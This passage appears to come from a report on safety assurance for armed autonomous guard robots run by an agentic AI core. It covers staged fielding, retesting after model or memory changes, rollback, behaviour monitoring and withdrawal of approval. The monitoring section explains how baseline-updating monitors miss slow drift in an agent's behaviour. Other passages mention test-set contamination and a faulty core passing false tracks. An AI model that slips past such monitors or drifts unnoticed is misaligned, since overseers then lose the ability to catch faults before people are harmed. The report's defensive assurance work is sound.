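| US military robot that selects and fires at people | Three senior officials, before development and again before fielding | Realistic tests, human judgment demonstrated, safety and security measures, legal review | The directive binds the department, but the deputy secretary can waive the senior review |
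| US military robot that fires only at people the supervisor selects | The ordinary weapons-buying authorities | The same kinds of test, a legal review and a written record of why no senior review is needed | The directive, without senior review |
| US supervised defence against drones | The ordinary authorities, on the faster timetable of the September 2026 memo | Earlier test results for the same use case, and a legal review in about 10 days | Department policy, which allows interim approvals |
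| British armed robot | The Ministry of Defence | Risk assessment under JSP 936, safety case, Article 36 review | Article 36 is treaty law, and JSP 936 is internal policy |
| Unarmed commercial robot in the EU | The manufacturer, with an outside body for some learned safety functions and some biometric AI | Technical file and risk assessment, plus accuracy, logs and oversight for high-risk AI | EU law, in stages up to August 2028; the standards are voluntary |
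| Unarmed commercial robot in the US | The maker and the buyer | No general federal requirement before sale | Workplace, security and liability law |
| US police robot | The police department, and in California an elected body | A public policy on use, with no general duty to prove an error rate | The Constitution and state or local law |
| US border robot | The agency and its parent department | Testing and an impact assessment for high-impact AI, unless waived | The Constitution, and executive policy that a president can change |

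## Fielding in stages and testing again after changes

After approval, the owner can give the system its authority in steps rather than arming all twelve robots at once, and can withdraw that authority if the results get worse. Richard and colleagues argue that some evidence about agentic systems can only come from using them, so officials have to keep renewing the decision to field one.

### Four stages

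A plan for the invented site might look like this. The numbers are assumptions, and the owner should finalize them before the first stage begins.

| Stage | Enter when | Evidence collected | Stop if | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation: the core labels people, but its output goes only to a log | The recognition, decision and fault tests are complete | The core's labels and the guards' own findings, for 60 days | The log shows more than 45 false hostile classifications, or has gaps | Head of the independent test team |
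| Unarmed operation: the robots can turn on lights, give warnings and call a guard | The error rate is within its limit in every common condition | Alarms, visitors' reactions and stop times, for a year | A robot injures somebody or fails to stop on command | Site commander, if the test team agrees |
| Limited authority: two armed robots where few people walk, with two supervisors on duty | The supervisor and interlock tests meet their limits, and officials have approved the weapon | Every recommendation of force, approval, refusal and blocked command, for a year | The core orders force without a valid approval, or a supervisor approves force against a harmless person | The approving authority |
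| Wider use: all twelve robots armed | The year of limited authority ends without an unresolved stop | Monitoring and repeated tests | Any earlier stop condition occurs, or essential evidence expires | The approving authority |

The guards must not see the core's labels during observation, because they may copy them. Sixty days of observation would include about 30,000 harmless encounters and two intruders. At the assumed error rate, the core would wrongly classify about 30 of the harmless encounters as hostile, so 45 would be a clear warning that the true rate is higher.

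Visitors may behave differently once the robots start speaking to them. A driver who used to walk straight to the gate may freeze, run or raise his hands, and the core will have few examples of this from the observation stage, so the unarmed stage has to test recognition again. The unarmed stage lasts a year because the owner needs results from every season. The guns should be physically absent during this stage, not just switched off in software.

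The limited-authority stage produces the least evidence, because the owner has put the armed robots where they meet few people. If they meet five harmless people a day, the core will wrongly classify about two of the roughly 1,800 they meet in a year as hostile, so most of the evidence about supervisors will have to come from staged events. Even with all twelve robots armed, a year without a wrongful shooting proves little. A system that wrongly shot somebody once every five years on average, 20 times the site's limit, would still have an 82% chance of getting through a year without doing so. Fielding in stages limits the number of people a bad system can hurt before somebody notices, but it can't confirm that the system meets the target of no more than one wrongful shooting in 100 years.

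### What counts as a change

Everybody would call a new recognition model a change. Other changes are easier to miss, and some happen without anyone touching the software:

| Change | Example at the site | Tests to repeat first |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The maker retrains the recognition program | Recognition in every condition, and the interlocks on the new model's mistakes |
| Altered instructions | Somebody tells an agentic core to disturb the night staff less | Staged decisions, especially at night |
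| Accumulated memory | The core has saved six months of notes about visitors | Staged decisions with a copy of the current memory |
| New sensor | The owner adds a radar | Recognition, merging of tracks, and delays on the network |
| Different site | The owner moves four robots to a harbour | Nearly everything except bench tests of unchanged parts |
| Changed behaviour by people | Staff start taking a short cut through the area where force is allowed | The count of people in that area, and the risk estimate based on it |

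The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires a new senior review when an approved weapon changes so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The change may be in its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the countermeasures expected from an adversary. The directive doesn't define how large a change must be to count as "substantial". Smaller changes after the first operational tests still need testing to check that they haven't weakened any critical safety feature.

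Testing after a change has to look for new operating states, and changes in how the system moves between states may require a new test of the whole system. Suppose a robot could ask for permission to fire only after moving from its safe state to patrolling, and an update lets it ask directly from the safe state. The update adds no new state, but the robot can now request force before anybody has checked that its picture of its surroundings is current.

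The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing AI-enabled systems, tells programme managers to write down the criteria that will trigger new tests after fielding. It lists new sensors, data and data feeds as reasons to measure performance again. But it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, on the grounds that test procedures for them are too immature. The manual would therefore not cover a central AI system built on a language model, although the directive would still apply if the robots were armed.

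Lugo and Davis traced a hypothetical AI programme through the Pentagon's rules for buying software. They found weak or missing guidance on when to retrain a model, how to trace its versions and what to do when its performance drifts. Other guidance filled some of these gaps. Their list of the main documents doesn't include the 2024 manual. A site's owner should write the triggers for retraining and responding to drift into the contract rather than assume the purchasing rules cover them.

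Changes to the agentic core's memory are the hardest to control. The owner could freeze the memory, but a core that keeps no record of yesterday's broken camera is less useful. Richard and colleagues describe a compromise in which engineers freeze the parts that choose actions and let only designated parts adapt. At the site, the core could learn when deliveries usually arrive but couldn't change its rules for recommending force. The learned schedule could still influence a recommendation, so testers would have to check that this separation works.

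### Finding the tests to repeat

An assurance case can show which tests a change affects if every result lists the software version, instructions, memory, sensors, site, people and date it depended on. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's September 2026 software instruction requires part of this record, a list of the AI models, versions and significant datasets that software teams used to generate or test software.

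When something changes, the assessor can work upwards:

1. List what the change affects, including parts that nobody meant to alter.
2. Find every test result that depended on one of those things.
3. Mark the claims that relied on those results as unsupported.
4. Return the robots to the latest stage that the remaining evidence supports until the new tests are complete.

If the maker retrains the recognition program, bench tests of the stop button still count, because its wiring hasn't changed. The claim that the interlocks stop 99 of every 100 wrongful shots may no longer hold, even though the interlocks haven't changed either, because testers measured that figure on the old program's mistakes. For example, the area interlock may have blocked nearly all the wrongful shots because the old program mostly misidentified people near the road. It will block hardly any if the new program mostly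 misidentifies people inside the permitted area.

If the owner adds an agent that schedules battery charging, Richard and colleagues would reopen the safety case for the whole system, because testing the new agent alone isn't enough.

### The problem with weekly updates

The site has 3,500 harmless encounters a week. If the core classifies them all correctly, the trial formula gives a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 1,170 on its rate of false hostile classifications. Supporting a rate of 1 in a million takes 16 years without an error. If the maker updates the core every week and each update makes the earlier evidence inapplicable, the count goes back to zero every week and never gets there:

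| Time between updates | Encounters with one version | Best supported claim, with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 3,500 | 1 in 1,170 |
| 30 days | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 year | 182,500 | 1 in 61,000 |
| 16 years | About 3 million | 1 in 1 million |

Even the weekly figure is optimistic, because it assumes a week without errors. A core that really makes 1 error in 1,000 would have only a 3% chance of such a week. A more typical week would have three errors, and the results would support an upper bound on the error rate of about 1 in 450.

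Frequent updates also make luck a bigger problem. Suppose all 52 updates in a year have an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, and each must complete a fresh test of 2,995 encounters without an error. Each update has a 5% chance of passing, so two or three will probably pass during the year.

Pooling data from a hundred similar sites running the same version would provide 350,000 encounters a week, enough to support an error rate of 1 in a million after about nine weeks without an error. Weekly updates would still be too frequent to collect that evidence. The pooled figure could also hide a site where the core does badly, such as a harbour where people carry fishing rods.

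If the core starts to mistake umbrellas for rifles, the owner can disarm the robots while waiting nine weeks for a fully tested repair. The owner can also install the repair early in unarmed robots, where a mistake usually just sends a guard to the fence unnecessarily. These measures weaken the best argument for frequent updates, which is that a delay leaves known faults in place.

### When earlier evidence carries over

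The count doesn't always have to start again. Engineers can replay stored encounters through the old and new versions and look for people whom only the new version calls a threat. The new version's error rate can't exceed the old one's by more than the rate of these new threat labels:

new false hostile rate ≤ old false hostile rate + rate of new threat labels

The engineers don't need to know the correct answers for this comparison, so they can use all 182,500 harmless encounters from the past year. At a tenth of a second each, the new version can process them in about five hours. If it produces no new threat labels, the update has probably raised the error rate by less than 1 in 61,000. If it produces 40, people have to examine only those 40 recordings.

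Engineers should compare every version with the one that passed the full test, not just with last week's. Weekly increases of 1 in 61,000 would add up to 1 in 1,170 over a year, which is no better than what a single week of testing without failures can show.

Replay has three important limits:

- The store contains only about 12 intruders a year. Detecting all 12 would rule out only miss rates above about 22%, so the site still needs staged intrusions.
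- The recordings show what the robots filmed under the old core. If a new agentic core would have sent robot 4 behind the shed, there is no picture of what it would have found, so testers have to stage its decisions again.
- Developers may train the core on the stored encounters, and it will then do better on them than on new visitors. The Pentagon's 2024 manual requires a separate test set that developers never see, and expects test sets to grow over time.

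The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, can agree to some changes to a device in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that makers of AI-enabled devices describe the changes they plan, how they will develop, test and introduce them, and their possible effects. The FDA reviews this plan along with the device, and the maker can then make the changes it describes without a new submission for each one.

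At the guard site, a plan might allow the maker to retrain the recognition program on new pictures from the same cameras, if the retrained program passes the hidden test in every condition. Adding a radar or letting the core recommend force in a new area would need a new decision. The method suits unarmed robots well. For armed ones, it is only as good as the tests in the plan, and it can't cover changes nobody planned, such as a new shortcut across the yard.

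### Updating one robot first, and going back

When software runs on the robots themselves, engineers can update one robot and leave the other eleven unchanged. CrowdStrike began staging its updates this way, on a larger scale, after its faulty file reached millions of computers. One robot has about 290 encounters a week. If it makes no errors in that time, engineers can rule out an error rate above about 1%, so a week's trial can catch a disastrous update but not one that makes the robot slightly worse.

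Trying a change on one robot first doesn't work when the change is to the core, because the core directs all twelve robots. The owner could run two cores and put one robot under the new version, but that core wouldn't have to merge twelve views or coordinate a patrol. If the two cores shared their tracks, the new one could also pass false tracks to the old one. A better test is to send all twelve robots' data to a copy of the new core whose orders don't reach the robots. The copy does the full recognition job and can't harm anybody, but it never has to deal with the results of its own orders.

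The new core eventually has to take over all twelve robots at once. An owner could disarm the robots for the first four weeks after each takeover, but if the core were updated weekly, they would never be armed.

Rollback means restoring an earlier version after a bad update. The 2024 manual says test organisations should support this ability, along with alerts, automatic disengagement and switching to a safer mode. But restoring the earlier program doesn't necessarily restore its earlier memory. If the new core wrongly marked a cleaner as suspicious and saved a note about her, the old core will read the same note. Engineers can restore a copy of the memory from before the update, but this also deletes any useful information the core has saved since then, such as a warning that one camera is broken.

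Testers should rehearse a rollback with a false note planted in memory and check that no robot still acts on it. They also have to cancel every open approval, since the supervisor gave it based on the faulty core's view of the situation. Rollback can't help until somebody notices the fault, and by then the fault will have affected every robot.

### Monitoring in service

The directive requires monitoring for changes in the surroundings, the data and the way people use the weapon. At the guard site, input monitoring might track brightness, the age of pictures and how far away people are. Behaviour monitoring might track how often the core returns "unsure", requests another picture or recommends force. The core's behaviour can change even when all the input measurements look normal, for example if its memory changes and it starts treating the same kinds of visitor differently. Richard and colleagues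 report that monitoring practice is more mature for data than for the behaviour of agents.

Monitors that keep updating their baseline can detect sudden changes quickly but may miss slow ones. Suppose the core normally requests a new picture in 95% of disagreements between robots, and this rate falls by one percentage point a week. A monitor that compares each week with the average of the previous four measures a difference of only 2.5 points. If its alarm is set at five points, it will not go off for months. A monitor that always compares with the original 95% gives the alarm in the sixth week. Richard and colleagues recommend a fixed baseline for this reason, but nobody has established how large a change in an agent's behaviour should trigger new tests or a rollback.

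No monitor of this kind can show whether the core's judgements are correct. Comparing the core with a frozen copy of the approved version reveals differences between them, but not errors they share, such as both mistaking a tripod for a rifle.

Checking a random sample of encounters will rarely find missed intruders either. Suppose detection drops to 50%, so that the core misses one intruder every 60 days. If guards carefully review 1% of all encounters, they will find a missed intruder about once in 16 years. Staging one intrusion a week would reveal the drop much sooner, because a core with 50% detection has only a 6% chance of catching four in a row.

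### Expiry dates, incidents and withdrawal

Some changes escape every monitor, so evidence should also expire. Richard and colleagues propose expiry conditions and a named owner for any uncertainty that remains after testing. At the site, the count of people in the permitted area might expire after three months and the supervisor test after six, or sooner if half the supervisors have left. Measured drift can help set these dates. If behaviour can shift by one point a week and the assurance case allows a shift of five points, the relevant test should be no more than five weeks old.

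Once a test result expires, nobody can rely on it, so the robots should automatically lose the authority that depended on it, even though the system hasn't necessarily become dangerous. If the robots kept that authority by default, staff at a busy site would probably keep postponing the retest.

Incident reports can reveal problems long before anyone is shot. Under the earlier assumptions about the core, supervisor and interlock, the site would have one wrongful use of force in about 55 years. Supervisors would wrongly approve force nearly twice a year, but the interlock would usually block the shot. Each blocked shot needs a report and an investigation, even though nobody was hurt. If the assumptions were right, six or more wrong approvals would occur in only about 1% of years, so six in one year would be a strong reason to disarm the robots.

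The reports also have to reach other sites that use the same core. The manufacturer of the Lohatla gun reportedly never told South Africa about an earlier failure abroad, so the owner's contract should require the manufacturer to pass on reports within a fixed time.

The directive explains when a modified weapon needs new approval, but it gives no procedure for withdrawing approval from an unmodified weapon whose performance has worsened. The site's own approval should include one. Any supervisor, guard or tester should be able to disarm the robots, and only the approving authority should be able to rearm them. Otherwise, a commander who is short of guards could restart the system before anybody understood the fault.

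Apollo Go's driverless taxis in Wuhan were withdrawn for four months. Reports in August said the service had resumed, but press accounts still disagreed about what caused the stoppage, so they don't show whether anyone had fixed it. An armed site should restart its robots only after engineers can reproduce the cause of the failure, a corrected version passes the same test, and someone who doesn't depend on the robots to guard the site gives new approval.
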